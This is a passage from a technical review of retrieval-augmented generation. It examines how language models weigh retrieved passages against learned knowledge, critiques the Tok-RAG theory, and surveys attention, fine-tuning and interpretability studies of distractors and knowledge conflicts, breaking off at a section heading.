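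$$v(z)\approx-n\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z^*)\big)\Big]$$

This formula explains why a model accepts retrieved text. When the retrieved concept predicts the passages better than the model's own concept does, the less probable the passages are under the model's own concept, the larger the first divergence and the less weight that concept keeps.

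### An example with three claims

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks where a company has its head office, and the only possible answers are Leeds, York and Hull. The model learned that the answer is York, but most of the retrieved text gives Leeds.

| Distribution | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text, $p_R$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model's own concept, $p(r\mid z)$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
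| Retrieved concept, $p(r\mid z^*)$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z)\big)=0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.1}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.8}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\approx1.456$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z^*)\big)=0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\approx0.120$$

With one passage, the factor on the model's own concept is $\exp(-1.336)$, or about 0.26. With five it is about 0.0013.

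To turn these factors into answer probabilities, suppose that the two concepts were equally probable before the model read anything, and that each gives the answers the probabilities in the table. Without retrieved text, the model gives York a probability of 55% and Leeds 35%. After one average passage, it gives Leeds 50% and York 40%. After five, it gives Leeds 60% and York 30%.

The result depends heavily on the prior, but several contrary passages can outweigh even a strong prior. If the model's own concept starts out 100 times as probable as the retrieved one, it is still about 26 times as probable after one passage. After five, the retrieved concept is about eight times as probable as the model's own.

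### Benefit, detriment and false passages

Xu and colleagues call the first divergence the benefit of retrieval. They reason that if the passages were perfect, $p_R$ would match the truth. The distance between $p_R$ and the model's expectation would measure how much of the model's knowledge was wrong or missing, and so how much it could gain from the passages.

They call the second divergence the detriment. A model that has adopted the retrieved concept should predict the passages well, so they attribute any remaining gap mainly to the model's "resistance" to claims that contradict what it learned. They take strong resistance as a sign of confidence, and conclude that the contradicting text could do more harm.

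The first version, *Unveil the Duality of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), defines the same terms, "benefit" and "detriment", by correctness. A benefit is a case where the model is wrong without the passages and right with them, and a detriment is the reverse. The divergences don't measure benefit or detriment in this sense, because they don't depend on which claim is true.

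This theory gives no way to tell a new fact from a false one, since both are improbable under what the model learned. In the example, if the company moved to Leeds after the model's training ended, the passages are right and the model improves by following them. If the company never left York, the passages repeat an error, but all nine probabilities in the table stay the same, and so do the divergences, the weights and the answer. The 1.456 nats of "benefit" then measure how strongly the passages pull the model towards a mistake.

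The term "detriment" has a related problem. Suppose the model resists more, so that under the retrieved concept it gives Leeds a probability of only 0.3 and York 0.6. The detriment rises from 0.120 to about 0.606 nats, and the factor on the model's own concept for one passage rises from 0.26 to 0.43. If the passages are false, this extra detriment makes the model less likely to repeat them. An appendix to the published paper treats the same divergence as a loss that the model reduces by learning from the passages, with $p_R$ as the "ground truth". That is a reasonable description of learning from accurate text, but a search system can't guarantee that the text is accurate.

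### The missing estimate of reliability

The weights above answer the question of which concept probably produced the passages. Whether the company is in Leeds is a separate question, and answering it requires an estimate of how often passages like these are right. Suppose that the model's belief before reading is the second row of the table, and that a single passage says Leeds. If such passages are right 90% of the time, and their errors fall equally on the other two cities, then

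$$P(\text{Leeds}\mid\text{passage})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.8\times0.05+0.1\times0.05}\approx0.67$$

If they are right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.18. If they are never wrong, it gives 1, however high a probability the model had given York.

The last case resembles Kim and colleagues' model trained on clean repetition, whose training documents gave it no reason to doubt a passage. Xu and colleagues' formula always gives the prior some influence, so on its own it doesn't explain why that model's knowledge had so little. The formula does explain this if it also includes an estimate, learned from the training text, of how reliable passages are.

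A broader version of the theory could include reliability. A concept might represent "a page from a careless website" as well as a subject, and its prior would then reflect how common such pages were in training. This would make the mismatch explanation similar to the competing explanation. Even in Xie and colleagues' original account, a model infers a shared concept because its training documents were coherent, so it learned in training to adopt a prompt's concept.

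*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) similarly argues that settling a knowledge conflict requires a prior for the deployment and a calibrated probability for each candidate answer. In its experiments, parametric knowledge gave little protection against wrong contexts by default. When given wrong contexts for questions they had answered correctly on their own, a Qwen model answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%, although both were allowed to use what they knew.

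### Choosing between two predictions at each token

Nobody can observe a model's concepts directly, so Xu and colleagues derive a test from quantities that a program can compute or estimate. They define two distances, each the sum of the absolute differences between two next-token distributions:

$$D=\big\|p(x_i\mid R,x_{1:i-1})-p_R(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\big\|_1$$

$$M=\big\|p(x_i\mid R,x_{1:i-1})-p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\big\|_1$$

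$D$ is the distance from the model's prediction with passages to the prediction of the retrieved text itself, and $M$ is the distance from the model's prediction with passages to its closed-book prediction.

Their first theorem places $D$ between two limits:

$$\|\Phi\|_1-\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z^*)\big)}\;\le\;D\;\le\;\|\Phi\|_1+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R\,\|\,p(r\mid z^*)\big)}$$

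$\Phi$ is the part of the prediction that comes from the model's own concepts. By the second theorem, benefit minus detriment rises, approximately, as $D$ falls. By the third, benefit equals detriment when $D=M$ and exceeds it when $D<M$. The practical rule is to trust a token produced with the passages if the prediction behind it is closer to the retrieved text than to the closed-book prediction.

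The decoding method, called X-RAG in the first version of the paper and Tok-RAG in the published one, runs the model twice in parallel, once with the retrieved passages and once without. If both runs produce the same token, the method uses it. If they differ, it compares three distributions: the prediction with passages, the prediction without them, and an estimate of the prediction from the retrieved text alone. It summarises each distribution as a weighted average of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and measures how close two averages are by the cosine of the angle between them. It then adds the chosen token to both runs, so that they continue from the same text.

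The retrieved text's prediction, $p_R(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})$, is the hardest of the three to obtain. Tok-RAG estimates it at a layer near the point where attention to the passages peaks, in the later part of the network. It scores each passage token by the attention the token receives and by its similarity to the word whose probability rises most in the remaining layers. The estimate therefore reflects how the model used the passages.

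One of the paper's examples is the question of who received the book of Galatians. Without retrieved passages, the model correctly names the apostle Paul as the author but places the recipient churches in Corinth. With passages, it correctly places them in Galatia but names Peter as the author. Tok-RAG takes "Paul" from the first answer and "Galatia" from the second.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model released in 2023. They varied the share of distractors, which were irrelevant passages that the retriever had ranked in its top ten. The table gives accuracy in percent at the lowest and highest shares.

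| Question set | Ordinary RAG, all distractors | Tok-RAG, all distractors | Ordinary RAG, no distractors | Tok-RAG, no distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43.8 | 53.5 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| WebQuestions | 23.9 | 32.9 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

Tok-RAG also outscored five other methods at every share of distractors tested, even though those methods used extra training or a separate filter. On longer tasks, it raised the score for Python code generation from 21.4 to 27.4 and for dialogue from 7.9 to 9.7. Running the model twice modestly increased memory use, from 17.5 to 24.0 gigabytes, and running time, from 1.95 to 2.24 seconds.

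A second experiment tested the comparison. The researchers cut sentences off at a known token and kept the cases in which exactly one of the two runs predicted that token. They measured how well Tok-RAG's rule identified the correct run using AUC, a score on which guessing gets 50 and perfect ranking gets 100. Across three models and four datasets, the rule scored between 57.9 and 81.9. It beat the best confidence-based alternative every time, but sometimes by less than one point. On Natural Questions, it scored only 57.9 with OPT-6.7B and 58.5 with Mistral-7B, so it often picked the wrong run.

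The question-answering tests used passages from Wikipedia and included distractors but no counterfactual passages. In a mostly accurate collection, text that adds something new to the model's knowledge is usually also true, so a rule that favors closeness to the passages will often pick the right token. But if a passage says "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the model copies it confidently, the prediction with passages is close to the retrieved text and far from the closed-book prediction, so the rule selects "Tokyo". Tok-RAG can help when a model's prediction is split between its learned knowledge and a passage, but it cannot reject a falsehood that the model already predicts confidently from the passage.

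Later work on token-level mixing still assumes that the passages are sound. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates one answer from the model's own knowledge and another from the documents. It trains the second to suppress the model's "internal hallucinations" in favour of the documents, then merges the two token by token. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 12.1% on five question-answering benchmarks.

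### Weak steps in the derivation

The published derivation drops the number of passages, $n$. One line multiplies the average by $n$, but the next omits it and states only that the two sides are proportional. This changes the result because the term is inside an exponential. In the example, $n$ accounts for the whole difference between a factor of 0.26 and one of 0.0013. The formula above restores $n$.

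Keeping $n$ makes the independence assumption more important. Passages retrieved for one question often come from pages copied from one another, and five copies of one report should not count as five independent reports. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying likelihoods counts evidence more than once when the observations depend on each other. Actual models may discount repeated evidence anyway. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's beliefs with evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples, to match the pattern in earlier studies. If evidence grew with, say, the square root of that number, five passages in the example would leave the model's own concept a factor of about 0.05, some forty times the theory's figure. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic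 Followers?* (2026) likewise found diminishing returns from redundant documents when the context already contained conflicting ones.

The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. Xu and colleagues argue that both limits on $D$ fall as benefit minus detriment grows. They reduce the lower limit to an expression of the form $\exp(-(B-H))-\sqrt{2H}$, where $B$ is the benefit and $H$ is the detriment. If $B$ stays at 1.456 while $H$ shrinks from 0.120 to zero, benefit minus detriment grows, but the expression rises from about −0.23 to 0.23 instead of falling. They add that the approximation improves as the detriment grows. But two probability distributions can never be more than 2 apart on this measure, and once the detriment reaches 2 nats, the upper limit is at least 2 and the lower limit is negative, so the theorem no longer restricts $D$.

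The proof of the third theorem goes from two equal divergences to two equal distributions, which doesn't follow. The distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) are equally far from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but they rank York and Hull in opposite orders. Each concept $z$ in the integral also has its own "benefit", so the theorem needs a rule for combining these benefits to make a single comparison between benefit and detriment. Tok-RAG is still a reasonable heuristic supported by its test scores, but those scores don't show that the underlying theory is right.

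### The difference in form drops out

Xie and colleagues were more careful about the awkward shape of a prompt. Their examples follow one another abruptly, as when "German" leads straight into "Mahatma Gandhi", and such transitions are rare in training text. They allow for an error at each boundary, and their main result holds only if the examples distinguish the right concept from every other by more than these errors:

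$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ is any other concept, $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are the errors from an unusual start and an unusual boundary.

Xu and colleagues carry a similar bounded factor for each passage through part of their derivation, but they treat the total as a constant and drop it. The total error for $n$ passages can grow in proportion to $n$, just as the evidence does. In the head-office example, each passage favours the retrieved concept by 1.336 nats, so a boundary error of 1.5 nats per passage would be enough to make the outcome uncertain.

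Longer passages help because they supply more evidence per boundary. However, the divergences cover every token of a passage, including its style and layout, and the disputed city may be only one token among hundreds. Much of what counts as new knowledge under the theory could therefore be unfamiliar wording.

Two experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that the omissions matter. In some settings, their small models did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the distracting structure of the prompt. The models also failed when the examples came from concepts absent from training. Retrieval is most useful for such unfamiliar material, where the theory has to assume that the model can form a suitable $z^*$. The theory therefore accounts for differences in content but not for the way a document's form can disrupt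 a chain of reasoning.

### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

This account assumes that a model weighs its context roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but direct tests count against that assumption. If a Bayesian learner imagines further data drawn from its own predictions, it should not expect those predictions to drift in any particular direction. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this requirement, called the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They found that language models violated it, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating beliefs in context. A rough Bayesian description may still predict the direction of a change in belief, but these results give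 little reason to trust its exact weights.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's final log-odds as its earlier log-odds multiplied by a weight, plus a shift towards the proposed answer due to the evidence. The weight would be 1 under Bayes' rule, but on an arithmetic test it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. At a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 100 to 1 count as only about 6 to 1. A single passage as strong as the one in the example would then leave the model's own concept less than twice as probable as the retrieved one, compared with 26 times as probable under Bayes' rule. The weight was also lower when the proposed value came from a tool than when it came from a user. Search results usually reach a model as tool output, so if the pattern extends beyond arithmetic, models may discount their own knowledge most when they use RAG.

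## Why the network has trouble separating good passages from bad ones

The Bayesian account describes how much weight a passage should get, but a language model has no separate component that calculates this weight. Passages affect the answer only through the transformer's layers, of which there are usually a few dozen. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In each layer, attention lets a position collect information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Any ability to tell good passages from bad ones has to come from these two operations.

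### How attention weights a passage

A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head turns the hidden state at a position into three shorter lists of numbers: a query $q$, which represents what the position is looking for, a key $k$, which represents what it has to offer, and a value $v$, which is the information it passes on. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

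where $d$ is the length of the lists. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. Papers usually write this for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that the ratio of two tokens' weights depends exponentially on the difference between their scaled scores, the numbers inside the exponentials above. If one token's scaled score is 1 higher than the other's, that token gets 2.7 times the weight. If the score is 3 higher, the token gets 20 times the weight.

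Suppose a prompt contains both "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Tokyo", followed by a question about the capital of France. If a head attends to the word after "the capital of France is", the keys for "Paris" and "Tokyo" are likely to be similar because the same words come before both, so their weights are likely to be close. The formula gives more weight to keys that match the query and has no term for truth. The weights also have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight.

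Attention can still, in principle, separate good passages from bad ones. Above the first layer, the model computes keys from hidden states that contain the results of earlier layers. If an earlier layer compared "Tokyo" with stored knowledge and recorded a mismatch, a later head could learn to give that token little weight. Whether models do this depends on training.

### The claim that training favours coverage

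*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that language models don't separate good passages from bad ones, because attention "is optimized for coverage, not discrimination". It argues that training rewards predicting the next token from all the tokens in the context. The paper does not test this claim. It cites studies in which one irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by up to 30%, but those studies measured answers, and a wrong answer can have causes other than attention. The argument also overlooks that training can discourage attention to useless tokens. If attending to a useless token makes the prediction worse, the loss goes up, and training reduces the attention weight on that token. Kim and colleagues' small models shifted attention away from passages after training on a few false ones.

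The paper also models the answer as an average over passages, $P(y\mid q,D_r)=\sum_i \alpha_i P(y\mid q,d_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention that passage $d_i$ receives. This is a simplification, since attention averages values inside each layer, not finished answers. Figures from Yeh and Li allow a rough check. On questions it could answer closed-book, one model was right 90.4% of the time with a relevant passage and 8.4% with a distracting one. With one relevant and three distracting passages, the formula predicts about 29% if all four get equal weight. The model scored 82.6%, which under the formula would require the relevant passage to have about 90% of the weight, and attention that only provided coverage would not give it that much.

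Direct measurements of attention also give mixed results. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, checking layer by layer whether attention between the question and a long document picked out the right paragraphs. The paper then built a search method on attention, which suggests that attention carries some information about relevance.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) found that this information can get lost when the prompt contains many documents. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal in one layer, the correct document's share of attention fell from 0.82 among 500 documents to 0.0018 among 10,000, a drop of 7.94 nats in log-odds. About 3 of these nats came from having twenty times as many documents, and the other 4.94 came from a drop in the correct document's score relative to the rest. The strength of the layer's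 attention output hardly changed, so later layers received a signal of the usual size that was mostly about other documents. However, a typical RAG prompt has 5 to 20 passages, so crowding on this scale can't explain why models follow a single false one.

### Relevance can depend on three tokens at once

*How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2024) gives a more specific reason for the difficulty. Suppose a passage says that Alice is exhausted but Bob is still very excited, and the question is how Bob feels. "Exhausted" describes a feeling, so it matches the question, but it is about the wrong person. An attention head compares only two positions at a time, but rejecting "exhausted" takes at least three pieces of information: the word itself, its subject "Alice", and "Bob" in the question.

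They prove a limit for a single layer. It can't judge the relevance of tokens in a document of length $n$ if

$$mpH\le \frac{c\,n\,H(w)}{\log\log n}$$

Here $m$ is the size of the hidden state, $p$ the precision of its numbers, $H$ the number of heads, $H(w)$ the amount of information needed to judge a token, and $c$ an unspecified constant. The left side reflects how much information one layer can pass along, and the right side grows with the document. The proof adapts a puzzle in which two people each hold a list of $n$ bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. In the worst case, they have to exchange $n$ bits.

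No such proof exists for real models, which have many layers. For these, the argument relies on a conjecture by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that any transformer solving a related three-way matching problem must grow substantially with the length of the input. A follow-up, *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026), presents this as an established result in its main text but calls it a conjecture in its appendix. It also concedes that Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, should in theory be able to solve the problem.

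The example about Bob is easier than the worst case. One layer can copy "Alice" into the hidden state of "exhausted", and the next can compare that state with "Bob" in the question. In general, the tokens to combine can't be determined in advance, so the model needs several layers to pack much of the sentence's meaning into each hidden state before it can evaluate the passage.

Those layers are also where the model reasons. The 2024 paper pictures reasoning as a tree whose depth can't exceed the number of layers. In a question about who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, one node might work out what *General Hospital* is. A passage can replace that node and any lower ones that served only it. The paper assumes that if a result would take $l$ layers to derive, reading it from a passage takes $\lambda l$ layers, with $\lambda$ below 1. Judging relevance adds another $t$. Retrieval then saves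 depth only if

$$\lambda l+t<l,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad l>\frac{t}{1-\lambda}$$

If filtering takes six layers and reading a result takes half as many layers as deriving it, the passage helps only with results that would have taken more than 12 layers to derive. Most retrieved passages supply basic facts, which the model would have worked out in lower layers. This may be one reason documents can make reasoning worse even when they contain no falsehoods, but neither paper measures $\lambda$ or $t$ in a real model.

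In a typical prompt the passages come before the question, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The model therefore processes every passage without knowing what to look for, and has to judge them all during the few tokens of the question. Putting the question first should help. When Liu and colleagues tried this with six models on five question sets, scores rose in 27 of the 30 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. Llama 3.1 8B went from 54.3 to 61.4% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, while GPT-4o gained only two points. The gains support the idea that a model needs to see the question early to judge relevance, but they don't show that filtering and reasoning compete for layers.

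### Why ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the useful tokens

If a large model has the capacity to filter, fine-tuning might seem enough to teach it. Liu and colleagues argue that this runs into a trade-off. They write the original attention score between two hidden states as $x_i^\top W x_j$. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to $W+\Delta W$, which adds $x_i^\top\Delta W x_j$ to the score. To filter well, this added term should be strongly negative for every irrelevant token and almost the same for every relevant one, since any variation among the relevant tokens changes how the model weighs them against each other. Their theorem says that keeping the relevant tokens' weights within a fraction $\epsilon$ of their ideal values requires

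$$\max_j\,(x_i^\top\Delta W x_j)-\min_j\,(x_i^\top\Delta W x_j)\;\lesssim\;\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $j$ runs over the relevant tokens. For an error of 5%, the added term can vary by only about 0.05. But to cut an irrelevant token's weight a hundredfold against the relevant ones, it has to differ by $\ln 100\approx4.6$. One matrix has to produce both the wide gap and the narrow band for tokens of every kind.

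The theorem assumes that the original attention among relevant tokens was already ideal. A fine-tuned model might find a better pattern, and one head could handle filtering while another handles reasoning. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning interfere when they share limited capacity, and that dividing them between heads would require changes large enough to make the model lose other skills. They cite earlier work for both replies but tested neither directly.

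Their remedy passes the added term through a function $g$ before adding it to the score:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\;x)&x\ge0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\;x)&x<0\end{cases}$$

The function is steep near zero, then nearly flat until about 5. With $\xi=5$, updates of 0.5 and −0.5 become about 2.3 and −2.3, which widens the gap between tokens the model slightly favours and those it slightly disfavours. Updates of 2 and 3 become 4.82 and 4.98, so two clearly relevant tokens get almost the same boost. Above about 5, the function returns $x$ unchanged, so the model can still distinguish among the most relevant tokens. Because a sudden change would disrupt the model, $\xi$ starts at 0 and rises gradually over the first 80% of training.

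They compared this method with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Both methods trained the same number of parameters. The table shows the average score over five question sets when the model received the top five retrieved documents.

| Model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
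| Mistral 7B | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

For every model, the modified method's average score was about two points higher than ordinary LoRA's. Ordinary LoRA itself gained 13 to 16 points, so the trade-off in the theorem can't be a severe obstacle here. Some of that gain may come from learning each question set's answer style, because the researchers trained and tested on the same sets. In a separate test with correct documents and three distractors, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.2 to 72.0 with LoRA and 74.2 with $g$. After training with $g$, attention was also weighted more strongly towards the answer tokens over the rest.

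One result in the 2024 paper fits the predicted trade-off better. LoRA raised Llama 3's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.71 with only the correct document in the prompt, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.50 with two distractors added. The paper's own method, DPrompt tuning, uses a small separate model to summarise each document into a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt. Because the summary is in a known place, the model can combine it with a token in one layer and compare the result with the question in the next. Accuracy with distractors rose to 0.58. Neither paper tested passages that contradict the model's knowledge, so their results concern relevance and offer little evidence about truth.

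### What moves the hidden states

If a relevance judgement needs many layers of processing, it should become visible only in later layers. Yeh and Li looked for such judgements in three instruction-tuned models, Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on four question sets. They gave each model questions either alone or with one passage that was relevant, distracting or random. GPT-5 sorted the retrieved passages, and the random ones came from searches for other questions. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most.

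In Llama4-17B, the states for relevant, distracting and random passages overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random passages had formed their own cluster. Those for relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and were not fully separate even at the final layer. A change of subject therefore affects the states fairly early, while differences between helpful and unhelpful passages on the same subject appear many layers later. This fits the idea that judging relevance takes many layers, though it doesn't show what else those layers were doing.

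Random passages moved the final state furthest from where it was without a passage, and the models were more likely to decline to answer after a large shift. When given a random passage, Gemma3-27B declined 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer without a passage. Its base version declined 3.8% and showed almost no shift. Instruction tuning evidently trained the model to decline when it detects a useless passage, so a model can detect a bad passage and still fail to answer a question it could otherwise answer.

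Relevant passages barely moved the final state. Yeh and Li conclude that such passages mostly confirm information a model already has and often fail to influence it when it lacks that information. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the model's answers. Gemma3-27B answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly with a relevant passage, and hard questions were by definition those it had failed without one. A shift that looks small on a two-dimensional plot can evidently change the answer.

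They also found that in the later layers of both base and tuned models, states with a relevant passage moved back toward the state without one. They interpreted this as parametric knowledge taking over. The last layers may instead mainly prepare the next token, so that two prompts leading to the same answer end in similar states. That would explain the convergence on easy questions without any competition between the passage and parametric knowledge.

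### Tracing right and wrong answers

Hidden states show that a passage had an effect, but not the path that effect took through the network. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mapped such paths with circuit tracing, a technique that replaces the feed-forward networks with simpler stand-ins and calculates how much each token's internal features contributed to an output token. In the resulting graph, the nodes are tokens and the arrows are contributions. The study built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets that require combining passages.

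Correct answers had longer chains of contributions and more connections than wrong ones, and they depended less on any single node. They also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, where the model combines information from different tokens. Wrong answers drew more on the early layers, which suggests that the model had matched the wording of a passage without working out how it related to the question.

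A second test used 667 questions with both supporting and non-supporting passages. In the first eight layers, more influence passed among the question's own tokens when the model went on to answer correctly, and more passed directly from the question to answer words in the passages when it went on to answer wrongly. Guo and colleagues describe the failure as the model forming an answer from matching text before it has properly processed the question. This resembles the problem that Liu and colleagues addressed by placing the question first.

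The graphs alone can't establish that early matching causes the errors, since harder questions might produce both sparse graphs and wrong answers. To test this, the researchers multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 in the lower layers, halved attention to the passages in those layers, and strengthened the question's influence on the words the model had generated in the higher layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% without retraining, which is causal evidence that the balance of attention matters. But they tested only one model, and they made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one helped. Most of the errors also remained.

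Circuit tracing is also limited because it holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The graph therefore shows what information moved along a connection but not why a head attended there, which is the step where the network would have to tell good passages from bad ones.

### Heads that serve both memory and context

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can both copy from the context and recall stored facts. They gave Gemma-2b false statements about capitals, either in a single substituted sentence or in a coherent paragraph with made-up supporting evidence. They then switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of the false and memorised answers changed. This overlap makes it harder for an operator to adjust a model's trust in the context by turning down one group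 of heads.

| Change in probability | Layer 8, head 0 off | Layer 15, head 6 off | Layer 9, head 3 off | Layer 13, head 5 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, single sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| False answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Memorised answer, single sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Memorised answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

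All four heads suppressed the false answer when it appeared in a single sentence, but the last two promoted it when it appeared in a paragraph. A head's contribution depends on the hidden states it receives from earlier layers. Changes to several heads can also cancel out. With the paragraph in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

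Li and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how such heads arise. A two-layer transformer learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying whatever followed an earlier appearance of the current word. A single second-layer head can store the rules for both, and in a simplified setting they show that ordinary training produces such a head. The two tasks never clash in training. When a prompt triggers both at once, the model gives the memorised fact if

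$$\exp(C_1)\,C_3<\exp(C_2)\,C_4$$

and copies otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the material for copying and for recall, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it outputs each answer. Their sizes depend on training, for instance on how many examples of each task the model saw. Nothing in the inequality depends on which answer is true. This is a mechanical version of learned trust, in which a conflict goes to whichever habit training made stronger.

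### Whether the contradiction registers

When a model repeats "Tokyo", it may have no internal signal of the conflict with what it learned, or the signal may have too little effect on the answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for such a signal with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (its internal numbers as it processes a prompt). They gave Llama 3 8B passages that either supported or contradicted its closed-book answer, and trained a probe on each layer to tell the two cases apart using activations from before the model produced its first word.

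The probes did no better than chance in the early layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its own knowledge, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. The two-layer gap between the peaks is weak evidence for that order, but the first result alone suggests that information about the conflict is available early enough to affect the answer.

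However, the probes may have learned to detect passages that read oddly. Their main test used NQ-Swap, and a passage with a substituted name can read oddly even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. A useful control would be to run the probes on substituted passages about facts the model never learned. Probing also can't show that the model uses what the classifier finds, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses.

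Li and colleagues provide better evidence that a model retains the correct answer after reading a false passage. Their method, JuICE, runs the model twice. It records the outputs of a few selected attention heads on the first run, then adds scaled copies of them on the second to push the model toward memory or context. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, unmodified Gemma-2b gave the true answer 0.2% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. With JuICE it did so 73.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% it reached with no false text. For Llama 2 7B, JuICE raised the figure from 0.2% to 83.0%.

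JuICE does not tell true passages from false ones, though, so someone outside the model has to decide which source to trust. When used to make Gemma-2b rely on the passage instead, it raised the rate at which the model followed the substituted passages in NQ-Swap from 38.7% to 58.4%.

For facts that a model has learned well, the evidence favours the view that the model registers the contradiction but still answers from the passage. With distractors, however, the hidden states for useful and useless passages never fully separate, so some of the failure seems to lie in recognising the bad passage. To establish that a model disregards a conflict signal, researchers would need to strengthen or remove that signal alone and check whether the answer changes. JuICE does not do this, because it selects attention heads by their effect on the answer, and those heads may have nothing to do with detecting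 conflict.

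## How inserted documents change the course of reasoning

Retrieved text can affect a reasoning model's answer even if the model takes no facts from it. The model's trace is often thousands of tokens long, so the text can change how long the model works, which method it tries and whether it checks the result.

### A document in the middle of a trace

Reasoning traces have a recognisable style. In an example from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), the trace for a puzzle about a two-digit number starts with "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and soon turns to whether there is a simpler way. The text is tentative, in the first person, and each line follows from the one before. The researchers then replaced one step with a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, finished prose that stated facts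 without hedging and had nothing to do with the previous line. A passage from a search engine would probably be closer to the subject, but its style would differ just as much.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that when a model runs code while it reasons, the tool's output may not match the model's own reasoning patterns and interrupts its line of inference. They also argue that these mismatches accumulate as the model makes more calls. These claims are plausible, but testing them requires measuring what models write after someone adds text to their context.

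### Irrelevant text before the trace

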